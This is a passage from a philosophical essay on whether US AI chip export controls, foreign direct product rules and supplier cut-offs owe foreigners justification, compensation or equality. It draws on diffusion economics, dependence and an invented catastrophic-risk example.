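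Such a broad definition also covers a company that outbids a Malaysian rival for the last batch of chips. This limits the rival's freedom, but few people would think the company owed it much of an explanation. Valentini shows that many more acts need justifying than Miller allows, but leaves open how demanding the justification must be.

Michael Blake bases equality among citizens on the state's coercion of them. He accepts that border controls coerce foreigners too, but says that different forms of coercion call for different justifications. A state owes the people who live under its property and tax law a justification of their relative shares, while it owes the people it keeps out a justification for excluding them.

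Abizadeh had already asked in 2007 what makes domestic coercion different. Border controls also affect people deeply, since people sell everything they own to cross a border. If duties of justice arose only from coercion through settled law, and not from official discretion, a state could escape its duties to foreigners by treating them lawlessly. Border controls also regulate production and exchange, so that feature does not set domestic law apart.

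Export controls fit this last point even better than borders do, because they help to decide who may own a means of production. But Blake can reply that an export rule for chips covers only one kind of good, while domestic law covers nearly everything a person may own, sell or inherit. That is a good reason to doubt that chip controls alone give foreigners a claim to equal incomes, but a government must still justify the controls.

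### Keeping technology and refusing to sell it

Suppose a country builds a frontier model and keeps it at home. Apart from any danger the model creates, foreigners can do everything they could have done if it did not exist, so keeping the model at home is non-assistance. A statist would ask for justification only if the model could relieve severe need with little sacrifice. A Rawlsian would add a duty to help burdened societies govern themselves. A cosmopolitan would want the resulting inequality justified even if no foreigner had asked to use the model.

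Whether a refusal to sell chips is coercive depends largely on who refuses. A company that chooses not to sell to Malaysia is only declining to help. Under export controls, however, the company often wants to sell and its government forbids it. The buyer would otherwise have had the chips, so the government is preventing the purchase and, on Valentini's definition, coercing the buyer.

On Miller's account, refusing to sell newer chips would need little justification as long as people in the buyer's country still had an adequate range of options, which they usually would if they could get older chips or find another supplier. On Nagel's account, the refusal would only have to respect those people's basic rights. A Rawlsian would accept protection against theft as a reason, but not maintaining American "technological superiority", which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) cites in its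 January rule on sales to China. A cosmopolitan would ask for evidence that the refusal leaves the world's worst-off people better off than any feasible alternative would.

### Stopping other countries from selling

A buyer who cannot get chips from an American company might turn to a factory in Taiwan. The *foreign direct product rule* can close that route too. It is really a family of rules, and the Bureau's *Foreign Direct Product Rules Analysis Table* sets out versions for spacecraft, military equipment and particular listed companies, among others. They work in broadly the same way:

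1. Each version starts from certain American technology or software, such as the programs that engineers use to design chips.
2. It covers foreign products that come directly from this technology. It also covers the output of a foreign factory if the factory, or a major component of it, is itself a product of such technology.
3. Most versions apply only to certain kinds of product, for example chips above a set performance.
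4. The product must also be going to a listed country or have a link to a listed company. For some versions, the test is what the seller knows about the deal.
5. If a product meets all the conditions, the Bureau treats it as "subject to" American export regulations. The seller must then get an American licence wherever those regulations require one, even if buyer and seller are both foreign and the product never enters the United States.

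Suppose a Taiwanese factory wants to sell advanced AI chips to a data centre in Singapore with a Chinese parent company. The factory relies on American design software and on Dutch machines with American components, so its chips fall under the rule. The sale then requires a licence because the buyer's parent company is Chinese. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces this requirement to November 2023 and reports that the Bureau confirmed in May 2026 that it still applied.

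American officials can enforce the rule abroad by putting a foreign company that breaks it on the Entity List, which cuts the company off from American suppliers. Völkerrechtsblog argues that most technology firms comply because being listed could put them out of business.

This is prevention towards the buyer in Singapore but a threat towards the factory, and most people would ordinarily call that threat coercion. Miller might not, because the factory remains free to sell to nearly everyone else. The threat also does not clearly meet Abizadeh's test, because losing suppliers is not physical force. Valentini's definition covers both the factory and the buyer.

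The best defence of the foreign direct product rule is that anyone who uses American tools accepts American conditions. A statist could find this sufficient if the company knew the conditions when it bought the tools. The defence is weaker when the US government changes the conditions after companies have built their factories around those tools, as it did in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

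A Rawlsian would also ask whether the factory's own country had agreed to the rule. If the Netherlands and Taiwan freely adopted the same controls, this objection would disappear, but the buyer would still have no chips. A cosmopolitan would apply the same test as to a simple refusal to sell, but the rule would be less likely to pass because it also removes the other suppliers who would have limited the harm.

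A government has almost nowhere to challenge another country's export restrictions. WTO rules cover some of them, but the government imposing them can invoke the national security exception. In a dispute over Russian limits on transit, a WTO panel rejected the American view that each member alone decides when the exception applies. According to Völkerrechtsblog, however, the ruling left governments much discretion, and no panel has yet applied it to AI chips. The WTO's Appellate Body has also stopped functioning, so a government that loses a case can block the result by appealing.

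The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which states coordinate controls on arms and sensitive technology, is no better as a place to appeal against restrictions. It works by consensus, and Russia has in effect blocked new controls on emerging technologies since invading Ukraine in 2022. The United States now acts alone or with small groups of allies. Foreigners could send comments on the AI Diffusion Rule, but had no real chance to contest its basic premises. Pressure within the United States can also change the rules quickly. In January 2026 a committee of the House of Representatives voted 42 to 2 for a two-year ban on selling China the newest generation of chips. The committee's members answer to American voters, not to the foreigners who would lose access to the chips.

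### Switching off what people rely on

A customer who loses access to a foreign model can end up worse off than if the supplier had never offered it. A hospital or land registry that has reorganised its work around the model cannot simply return to its old methods, because the people who knew them may have left.

The supplier is in a similar position to Valentini's chief executive. The company never had to hire its employees, but once they have arranged their lives around the job, it owes them reasons for dismissing them, and many people would say notice and some pay as well. How much a supplier owes likewise depends on what it led its users to expect. Withdrawing access is close to non-assistance if the contract warned that access might end at any time, but closer to a harm if the supplier promised continuity to win the business.

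Owners of chips that have already been delivered still depend on rules about using and repairing them. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reports that the May 2026 guidance lets genuine data centre operators who otherwise follow the regulations go on using and servicing such chips "until further notice". The Bureau can therefore end this protection whenever it likes. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Washington's changes of policy also make planning difficult for supply-chain partners such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan. It advises middle powers to be careful about relying for their security on AI systems they do not control.

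A statist can argue, without appealing to equality, that states must keep their agreements and avoid harming foreigners. A government that cuts off dependent users should therefore normally give notice, allow time to switch or pay for the damage. A Rawlsian would want these terms in the original agreement. A cosmopolitan would also consider who loses the service, because the same interruption does more harm where people have few alternatives. An emergency may justify cutting access at once, as the US government did in June 2026, but it does not justify making users bear the whole loss.

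### Bans, sanctions and bombs

A state that signs a treaty against building frontier AI limits its own freedom, while a state that refuses to sign faces the threat of sanctions. In an earlier version of her article, Valentini (2009) treats economic sanctions as a clear case of one state coercing another.

Under Miller's distinction between prevention and coercion, an effective ban on building frontier AI would probably be coercive. An order not to build is by itself prevention, because it closes only one option. But a ban is hard to enforce unless states also admit inspectors and report or surrender their chips, and sanctions would compel these particular acts. Sanctions that cut off medicine or spare parts for power stations could also leave ordinary people without adequate options.

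A statist who values self-determination would require evidence that the forbidden project threatened people elsewhere. A Rawlsian would allow sanctions against an aggressive outlaw state, but would expect a well-ordered people to have helped make any rule enforced against it. A cosmopolitan would ask who suffers from the sanctions. A ban on chip imports is easier to defend than a general trade embargo, which would harm farmers who have no influence over the government's computing programme.

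Bombing a data centre is coercion in any ordinary sense. Abizadeh's test of physical force concerns force against persons, so destroying an empty building at night would not automatically meet it. Yet nobody would conclude that the attacker owed the owners no justification. Valentini's definition fits this case better, because the attack deprives people of important resources.

None of the three views allows a state to attack a data centre just to keep its lead in AI. Rawls permits war only in self-defence, and Nagel holds that the technicians inside the building have basic rights whatever their nationality. Cosmopolitans care less about sovereignty for its own sake, but they would take into account everyone the attack endangered, including patients whose hospital ran its systems in the same data centre.

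### To justify, to compensate or to equalise

A government has a duty to justify its restrictions even before anyone uses force. The duty begins when it overrides a willing seller, because the buyer's lack of chips then results from its decision. Abizadeh distinguishes two things this duty might require. On the liberal view, the government must be able to justify a rule to everyone subject to it, taking their interests into account. The democratic view also requires that those people can take part in making the rule. If an official in Washington wrote an export rule that was fair to every country but gave foreigners no part in making it, the rule would pass the liberal test and fail the democratic one.

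The case for the liberal duty is stronger for most chip controls, because this duty requires only that the government count the buyers' interests and have reasons they could accept. Abizadeh's argument for participation depends on coercion, and most buyers are not coerced in his sense. *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* criticizes his argument and would narrow it further, so that a state owes democratic legitimation only to people who are subject to its coercion involuntarily and indefinitely. A permanent treaty ban enforced against states that never joined would meet this condition, and the foreign direct product rule might meet it for the factories it threatens.

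Countries could take part without having equal votes. For borders, Abizadeh suggests giving more say to foreigners who need the option of entry to have an adequate range of choices, and less to those for whom it has little value. Applied to chips, this approach would give a country whose industry depended on them more influence than one that bought very few. Völkerrechtsblog calls for public criteria, a role for affected states in setting them, and some form of review.

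The Wassenaar Arrangement is a modest precedent. In 1996 it replaced CoCom, a Cold War committee through which the Western allies had restricted exports until the 1990s, and in which the affected states had no part. Wassenaar included more countries and published its control lists, but its consensus rule also gave Russia a veto. A body that could question a control and demand reasons, but not block it, would avoid that problem, although governments would have to find a way to show it secret evidence.

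Whether a government has a duty to compensate people for a control depends on why it imposes the control and who is harmed. Governments pay landowners when they take land for a road, even if the road is justified. Similarly, if honest Malaysian companies lose business because the United States is trying to stop chip smugglers, they are losing money for other people's security and have a reasonable claim to compensation. A government that wanted the chips to attack its neighbours has no such claim. Nagel would probably reject even the companies' claim unless the controls broke an agreement or violated basic rights, but someone can accept their claim without believing in global equality.

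Compensation is also much smaller than an equal share. Suppose two countries have equal populations and average incomes of 100 and 40, and that the poorer one would have reached 46 if the richer one had let it buy chips. Compensation would be 6. Equalising the incomes would take a transfer of 30, and the refusal to sell does not explain the other 24. Cosmopolitans who want the full transfer must justify it by appealing to the unfairness of birthplace or to the world economy as a whole. In *Two Pictures of the Global-justice Debate* (2014), Valentini also defends the view that global justice requires "more than statist assistance, but less than full-blown cosmopolitan equality", against Kok-Chor Tan's objection that she has not shown why it should require less than equality.

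Controls might create a duty to equalise if they became far more extensive. If people in every country needed an American licence for any serious use of AI, and most work depended on AI, American rules would shape foreigners' lives much as domestic law shapes citizens'. Blake's argument for equality at home would then start to apply to foreigners. Today's controls are much narrower, and most people in the countries they cover can work, trade and own property without an American licence.

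## Does exclusion from the frontier keep countries poor or dependent?

Nobody knows how much income any real country loses by being unable to buy chips, yet every theory of global justice relies on some guess about it. Rawls thinks a people's wealth depends mainly on its political culture and institutions. If he is right, a well-governed country that cannot build frontier AI should still prosper by making good use of what others build. Pogge and James think the rules between countries matter a great deal, so a foreign licensing office's decisions could hold back even a well-governed country. Statists also need the evidence, because they accept a humanitarian duty that would apply if a restriction left people in severe need.

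The best evidence would come from comparing similar countries, some with free access to chips and some without. The AI Diffusion Rule would have nearly allowed this comparison, since it put Spain in the top tier and Portugal in the middle one, but its quotas never took effect. The remaining evidence comes from economic history, economic theory and early data on AI. Much of it concerns countries that use a technology too little, which is a different problem from being unable to build it.

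### Technologies that arrive but spread slowly

Most countries did not invent the technologies they now rely on, and some of them became rich anyway. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri 2018) studies how technologies spread between countries over two centuries (twenty-five major ones, by the 2014 draft's count). It estimates how long each technology took to reach a country (the adoption lag) and how heavily people there then used it (the intensity of use). For example, a country might get its first tractors only ten years after the United States and still plough most of its fields with oxen decades later.

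Comin and Mestieri found that adoption lags in poor and rich countries have converged, while intensity of use has diverged. In their model of economic growth, differences in lags account for a significant part of the widening income gap in the nineteenth century, and differences in intensity account for the widening in the twentieth. In the paper's first version, they attribute 80 per cent of the divergence between rich and poor countries since 1820 to these changes in how technology spread.

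*How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, extends the method to 31 technologies, including newer digital and energy ones, in 139 countries. The average lag was 41 years. Developing economies used the technologies 53 per cent as intensively as advanced ones, although there are some signs that this gap has begun to close.

Chatbots reached much of the world within months, so if AI follows the pattern of the twentieth century, the income gap will depend mainly on how intensively countries use it. These studies count against the idea that a country must build a technology to benefit from it. But they do not show why poor countries use technologies less, so they do not settle the dispute between Rawls and the cosmopolitans. Bad government could explain the low use, as Rawls would expect, but so could patents and trade rules that make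 equipment expensive. Low use may also be partly a result of low income.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument about great powers in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. According to the University of Oxford's summary, the book combines case studies of past industrial revolutions with statistical analysis, and emphasises institutions that help to spread new technology through the whole economy. It focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which are useful in nearly every industry. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding attributes Britain's early lead to the gradual spread of iron machine-making and mechanisation through its economy, which went further than in France or the Netherlands. He says people looking for the source of that lead are drawn instead to the cotton industry, which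 grew faster.

If AI is similar, a country with thousands of engineers who can fit it into factories and hospitals may do better than a country with one famous laboratory. But Britain, France and the Netherlands could all make their own machines, so their history is weak evidence about a country that another government prevents from buying the machines.

### Cheaper to use, dearer to build

Heavy use of AI is more realistic for poor countries if AI is cheap. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Some prices have fallen much faster. Scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025, and less than eighteen months later it cost 0.04 cents.

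Such estimates depend heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about threefold a year, on a set of competition mathematics problems, to 1,000-fold. Even the slowest rate would make a large difference to a poor country. If prices fell threefold a year for five years, a job that costs $100 today would cost about 40 cents.

These figures are for a fixed level of performance, but the cost of competing at the frontier has risen. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. The yearly rate rose about ninetyfold, though the money pays for serving customers as well as training models. A country without tens of billions of dollars to spend therefore gains less each year from permission to build frontier AI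 and more from access to ordinary AI.

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, also make exclusion less harmful. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reported that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several measures. The strongest open-weight models overall are now Chinese and trail the best public models by some months. A country's engineers can adapt open-weight models to local needs, which gives the country some of the experience that comes from building models.

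A delay of a year can still be harmful. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in November 2026 that the length of the (mostly software) tasks leading models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). At that pace, a model one year behind can manage tasks only about a tenth as long. This may not matter to a clinic that wants help with patient records, but it would matter a great deal to a bank under attack by someone with the newest model. Companies also keep some of their strongest systems from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, so comparisons with public models understate the gap.

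### From access to income

About a quarter of the world's people are not online, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), and the prices of models matter little to them. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but the panel, which the General Assembly set up in 2025, finds that the global South lags far behind the global North. It distinguishes access to AI from adoption, which means that organisations have built AI into their work. Adoption takes skills, data, money and a willingness to change how people do their jobs, and economic gains come only after adoption.

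In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. The screening saved the sight of thousands because a care network could already treat the patients it identified. The same software would have done much less good in a country where nobody could treat them.

A trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye found that access to AI can even harm learning. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on mathematics practice problems than students without AI, but they did worse on a later assessment. A version that gave hints and guided students step by step raised practice scores by 127 per cent and reduced the later harm. Both chatbot groups had access to AI, so the difference between them came from the design of the tool.

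Rawls could cite both examples, because they show how much depends on what a society does with a technology. But a network of eye clinics requires money as well as good government, and a poor country may be unable to afford one even if its officials are honest. The United Nations panel also warns that most research on the effects of AI covers large firms and formal jobs and comes from rich, English-speaking places, although two thirds of the world's workers live elsewhere.

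Legal exclusion probably explains little of the gap in AI use so far. Most poor countries have faced no legal barrier to using ordinary AI services, yet they still use them less. The gap does not show what would happen if a government did cut poor countries off, or whether having an AI industry at home makes firms adopt AI faster.

Some evidence suggests that local development helps. The panel reports that an AI health assistant in one country's national health app was right in 93 per cent of first assessments of patients, compared with 85 per cent for a similar foreign product. This is only one comparison from one country, and it supports building tools for local conditions, which does not require a frontier model.

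### How a country can lose from AI made elsewhere

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, explain how AI could make a country poorer even if nobody denied it anything. Their concern is that AI may reduce the world's demand for cheap labour and raw materials, which are what many developing countries sell. Their model for labour works as follows:

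1. A developing country has unskilled workers but no capital. It exports simple goods, such as textiles, and imports what its people consume.
2. Rich countries combine these goods with capital to produce final output, *Y* = *K*^α *L*^(1−α). Here *K* is the world's capital, including machines and the skills of trained workers, *L* is the world's unskilled labour, and α is the share of income that goes to capital.
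3. Markets are competitive, so an unskilled worker earns (1−α)*Y*/*L*. In this model that is also the country's *terms of trade*, the amount of imports it gets for each unit it exports.
4. An invention allows capital to do some of the work that labour did, which raises α. Producers adopt it only if it increases output, which requires *K*/*L* to be greater than 1 in the model's units.

The invention pushes wages up by making the world more productive, but it also pushes them down by giving workers a smaller share of world output. Wages fall on balance if *K*/*L* is below e^(1/(1−α)), where e is about 2.72.

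Suppose there are 3 units of capital per worker and α rises from 0.4 to 0.5. Output per worker then grows by about 12 per cent, from 1.55 to 1.73, but the wage falls by about 7 per cent, from 0.93 to 0.87. The developing country lives on wages alone, so its income also falls by about 7 per cent, even though world output rises. With 10 units of capital per worker, the same invention would raise wages by about 5 per cent, because labour would be so scarce that saving some of it would make everyone much more productive.

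Korinek and Stiglitz reach a similar result for exporters of oil or metals if AI helps industry use less of these resources. A government can tax winners to compensate losers within its own country, but here the winners are abroad, and no government can tax them on the losers' behalf.

Over time, higher returns encourage people to invest, and more capital per worker raises wages. If capital and labour are the only inputs, and investors keep requiring the same return, workers end up better off than before the invention. But if production also needs an input nobody can make more of, such as land, its owners may take the gains, and workers may be worse off even in the long run.

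In this model, the developing country loses because other countries use AI, even though nobody forbids it to build or use AI itself. A right to develop AI would not help, because the country lacks the capital to exercise it. More capital, new kinds of exports or a share of the winners' gains would help. This is awkward for Rawls, because the country becomes poorer without any change in its culture, institutions or decisions.

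Rawls could reply that a well-governed people adapts. Korinek and Stiglitz cite South Korea, which rejected advice to specialise in rice. But they fear that AI will stop other countries from developing as South Korea did, starting with factories that used cheap labour. A poor country's shirt factories, for example, could not compete if machines in the United States made shirts for less.

A country can be left poorer without being wronged, since people do not usually wrong their competitors by inventing a better machine. Nagel would therefore see no injustice here, but he would accept a duty to help if people fell into severe need. Korinek and Stiglitz think this could happen where wages are already close to subsistence. Beitz's global difference principle applies to the gap whether or not anyone caused it wrongly.

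Korinek and Stiglitz also argue, without a formal model, that leading countries could become "superstar countries" that collect most of the profits from AI. One reason is AI's tendency towards natural monopoly, which the Cairo Review also describes. Leading companies also gather data and skilled researchers that help them stay ahead. Governments paid for much of the basic research behind earlier technologies and made it freely available, but private companies now keep much of the important knowledge about AI to themselves, which makes it harder for others to catch up.

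This argument does concern being unable to build frontier AI, and the evidence since 2021 is mixed. Falling prices and open-weight models have given users more of the gains than would be expected under a simple monopoly. But a few companies still dominate chips, cloud computing and frontier training, and the United Nations panel notes that other firms have to pay them for access. These companies can still make very large profits even when prices fall quickly.

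Korinek and Stiglitz do not claim to know how strong these effects will be. The forecasts they cite for the share of jobs at risk range from 9 per cent to almost half, and they accept that AI may help workers more than it replaces them. They think that even a 10 per cent chance of a large loss would justify preparing for it. Newer forecasts vary just as widely. Among those the panel reviews, in a cautious one AI adds less than 1 per cent to productivity over ten years, while in one scenario of full automation output rises tenfold and real wages fall sharply. The early data on jobs come from rich countries and conflict. Employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen by about 15 per cent relative to other workers, but Danish studies find almost no effect. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore show that AI could reverse the gains of developing countries, but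 not that it has begun to.

### Where the computing power is

The location of the chips is the clearest evidence that countries are excluded from building frontier AI. According to the United Nations panel, the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15 per cent, and all other countries together had 10 per cent. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13.

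China therefore produced about a third of the notable models with much less than a third of the computing power. But many notable models are well short of the frontier, and a small country without China's very large number of engineers could not expect to do the same. The difference in scale at the top is also large. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee.

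These figures do not show whether a country is unable to build frontier AI or unable to use it, because the same chips are used for both and a data centre in Texas can serve customers in Jakarta. They also do not show that a country without large clusters will be poor. Denmark and Switzerland are among the countries that share the remaining 10 per cent, and they are among the richest in the world, so a country can be outside the frontier without being poor. But both were rich before frontier AI existed, so their example does not prove that a poor country can catch up without building it.

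### Growing richer and staying dependent

A country's dependence on a supplier is how much it would lose if the supplier withdrew. Suppose a country's income is 100 without AI and rises to 110 once its hospitals, banks and tax office rely on a foreign model. If the supplier cut it off, income would fall to 95, because the old systems and the people who ran them are gone. The country is 10 richer than before, but the supplier can now threaten it with a loss of 15. That potential loss would not appear in any measure of growth while the service was running.

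The directive of June 2026 proved that a government can cut off foreign users within days. The documented responses, such as the alarm in Canada and Chatham House's advice to middle powers, were mostly warnings and do not measure what users lost. An interruption of less than three weeks also reveals little about the effects of a long one. Washington did not use the directive to bargain with other countries, since the conditions for lifting it applied to Anthropic, so the episode is not evidence that governments have yet used AI to extract concessions from one another. It also concerned only the use of AI, not its development.

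A country can become dependent without anyone threatening it. The United Nations panel says that countries relying on foreign models, cloud services and data may gain access to AI while losing practical control over its standards, safeguards and fit with local conditions. Models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. A fraudster in East Africa might use AI to write to victims in a local language and take their money through a mobile payment service, and an American company's safety tests might never cover this. The panel also cites a count that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main international discussions on AI governance. These countries need people who can test and adapt models, and a place in those discussions, more than they need a frontier data centre.

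A second supplier would weaken any threats made by the first, and China presents itself as one. Chen (2026), in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*, reports that at a conference in Shanghai in July, China was courting developing countries with offers of training and infrastructure while seeking more influence over global rules. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, said there that Mongolia was ready to develop AI with other countries, including China. But a second supplier helps only if a country can switch to it. If a country's data centres need American chips and its software needs Chinese updates, either government can disrupt its AI systems.

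Suppliers can also depend on their customers and on each other. The panel points out that a single company holds at least 80 per cent of the world market at several steps in AI production. These companies include the Dutch machine maker ASML, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC and the American chip designer Nvidia. The United States has most of the world's AI computing power but could not easily replace ASML or TSMC. This gives the Netherlands and Taiwan some protection against American pressure, although neither builds leading models. Few poor countries control anything the AI industry needs as much.

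Most countries can protect themselves more cheaply with open-weight models. Once a ministry has a copy on its own machines, the developer cannot take it back, and sensitive data need not leave the country. But the panel also notes that anyone can remove the safeguards from such a model, and that its developer can neither see nor stop misuse.

A ministry could also use the best foreign model every day and keep an open one ready as a backup. In the example above, if the backup kept income at 107, the supplier could threaten a loss of only 3 instead of 15. The backup would need chips, either at home or in a country the ministry trusted, and staff who could run them. Training a frontier model takes far more of both. A rule that denies a country even this modest number of chips therefore does more to keep it dependent than a rule that only forbids it to train frontier models.

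## What catastrophic risk changes in each theory's verdict

Countries can recover from poverty and dependence, but not from a catastrophe that kills everyone. Many AI researchers think future AI could cause one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent.

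If such estimates are even roughly right, philosophers who disagree about sharing income across borders may still agree that governments should limit frontier AI development, but that agreement would not settle which states may continue it.

### Harm prevention limits every builder

The argument from harm prevention runs as follows:

1. People have a claim that others should not expose them to a serious risk of death without a good enough reason.
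2. This claim does not depend on citizenship or shared institutions.
3. Developing the most capable AI systems exposes people everywhere to such a risk.
4. A state therefore needs a justification that takes foreigners' lives into account before it builds these systems or lets its companies build them.

All the theories accept the first two steps. Even Nagel (2005), in *The Problem of global justice*, treats basic rights as universal. *Duties to the Global Poor and Minimalism about Global Justice* calls the views of Nagel, Rawls and Miller minimalist because they require little positive help across borders. But a duty not to endanger people is a negative duty, so minimalists can accept it in full. The third step is an empirical claim, and anyone who thinks the risk is tiny will reject it.

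The argument from catastrophic risk applies to every builder. Suppose each frontier project has an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Four projects together then carry a risk of almost 19 per cent. That is a good reason to have one project instead of four, whether that one is American, Chinese or Brazilian. Choosing between them takes a further premise with its own evidence, such as that one state's developers are more careful than the others, or that nobody can make the present leaders stop.

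Nuclear weapons raise a similar problem. *Just and Unjust Proliferation* (Bass 2020) finds most of the moral arguments that governments have given since 1945 for acquiring them badly flawed. The best arguments appeal to self-defence and supreme emergency, but few states meet their conditions. Under Bass's standard, a state could acquire strategic nuclear weapons only to withstand a radical enemy, and only after exhausting all reasonable alternatives. It would have to answer to its people, never use the weapons for blackmail or help others to get them, and work to resolve its conflicts so that it could disarm quickly. Bass points out that the established nuclear powers often fall short of this standard too, which means that much of the case against new nuclear states also supports disarming the existing ones.

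The present leaders in AI are in a weaker position than the nuclear powers in one respect. A government can keep a nuclear weapon and promise not to use it, but developing frontier AI may itself be dangerous, and a promise of restraint gives little assurance if the developers cannot control what they build.

### An invented example

Suppose the world has three states with equal populations. One is at the frontier of AI, one is middle-income and one is poor. The figure for each state's prospects measures how well a typical person there will do if no catastrophe occurs. A catastrophe would reduce everyone to zero. The numbers are invented.

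Under open development, any state may build frontier AI. Under exclusion, only the frontier state may, and it either keeps the gains or shares them. Under a halt, nobody may build it, but a small risk remains because someone might do so in secret. A state's expected prospects are its prospects if no catastrophe occurs, multiplied by the chance that none does. For example, under open development the poor state has prospects of 40 and a 0.8 chance of avoiding catastrophe, so its expected prospects are 40 × 0.8 = 32.

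| Arrangement | Prospects without a catastrophe (frontier / middle / poor) | Chance of catastrophe | Expected prospects (frontier / middle / poor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open development | 100 / 70 / 40 | 20% | 80 / 56 / 32 |
| Exclusion without sharing | 110 / 55 / 30 | 5% | 104.5 / 52.25 / 28.5 |
| Exclusion with sharing | 100 / 65 / 45 | 5% | 95 / 61.75 / 42.75 |
| A halt for all | 80 / 55 / 30 | 2% | 78.4 / 53.9 / 29.4 |

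A global difference principle favors exclusion with sharing, because the poorest get the most under that option, 42.75. The frontier state would have 104.5 if it kept the gains and 95 if it shared them. All three states do better with sharing than with open development or a halt, so the main conflict of interest is over whether the frontier state shares.

If the frontier state will not share, the poorest do better under open development (32 against 28.5), even though the risk is four times as high. Exclusion without sharing is better for them only if the risk of open development exceeds 28.75 per cent. A cosmopolitan who takes the danger seriously can therefore still reject a two-tier regime that offers the poor nothing.

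Not every cosmopolitan would use the difference principle. Someone who objects to the gap itself, as Caney does, might prefer the halt, because if the world survives, the gap between the frontier state and the poor one is 50 under a halt and 55 under exclusion with sharing. Under Harsanyi's rule of maximising the average, the best arrangement is the same as under the difference principle, but exclusion without sharing comes second rather than last.

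Suppose that a society in a surviving world needs a level of 35 to run decent institutions, and that Rawls's duty of assistance ends there. The poor state reaches only 30 under exclusion without sharing and under the halt, so well-ordered peoples would owe it help until it reached 35. They would owe it none under the other two arrangements. With that help, exclusion would give the poor state expected prospects of 33.25, slightly more than open development does. A Rawlsian could therefore accept exclusion with limited aid, as long as the excluded peoples had agreed to it on fair terms. The middle-income state would get no assistance.

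Nagel's humanitarian duty has a lower threshold, which is severe need. If that threshold is 20, nobody in a surviving world falls below it under any of the arrangements, so his view requires no transfer.

It can still condemn exclusion without sharing. The middle-income and poor states have the same prospects as under the halt, 55 and 30, but their people face a 5 per cent chance of death instead of 2 per cent. The frontier state gains 30 points by exposing them to the extra risk. One can object to a state endangering foreigners for its own benefit without appealing to a principle of equality.

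Payment might answer that objection for someone who thinks money can make up for a risk of death. In expected terms, raising the poor state from 30 to about 31 and the middle-income state from 55 to about 57 would leave both as well off as under the halt. Those levels are far below the 45 and 65 they get under exclusion with sharing. Such small increases also seem far too little compensation for a risk of death, which is a reason to doubt the use of expected values here.

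### Disputed probabilities and doubtful promises

The chances of catastrophe are the least certain figures in the example, because nobody has built a superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) and so there are no past cases to count. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers asking a council of experts to estimate the risk, and explains why governments might reject its estimate. They might weigh unemployment and rogue AI differently from the council, or be more or less cautious. They would also see a binding estimate as a limit on their sovereignty.

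The risk of open development matters little for the poor state, which would get 40 from open development even if it were perfectly safe, less than the 42.75 it would get under exclusion with sharing. The middle-income state does better under open development whenever the risk is below about 12 per cent, and serious estimates of the danger from AI fall on both sides of that figure. A country such as Brazil or Malaysia therefore has good reason to ask who produced an estimate, especially if the experts work in the country that would keep the exclusive right to build.

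The poor state has to worry about whether the frontier state will keep its promise. Let *q* be the chance that it does, and suppose the poor state falls back to 30 if it does not. The poor state's expected prospects are then 28.5 + 14.25*q*, which exceeds the 32 it gets from open development only if *q* is at least 25 per cent. If open development carried a risk of 10 per cent instead of 20, *q* would have to be about 53 per cent. So the less dangerous open development is, the more reliable the promise must be, and the stronger the case for payment in advance.

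### Extinction, future people and equal rights

Expected-value calculations treat extinction as a very large loss of income. By this method, the poor state should prefer exclusion with sharing to the halt until the risk of extinction under exclusion reaches almost 35 per cent. Few people would accept a one-in-three chance of everyone's death to raise their prospects from 30 to 45. Open development also looks more equal than the halt, with an expected gap between the frontier and poor states of 48 rather than 49, because it is more likely to kill everyone.

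Rawls's early rule of comparing options by their worst outcomes cannot rank the arrangements, because the worst outcome of each is zero. Choosing the arrangement least likely to end in catastrophe would break the tie in favour of the halt. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable. They point out that the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

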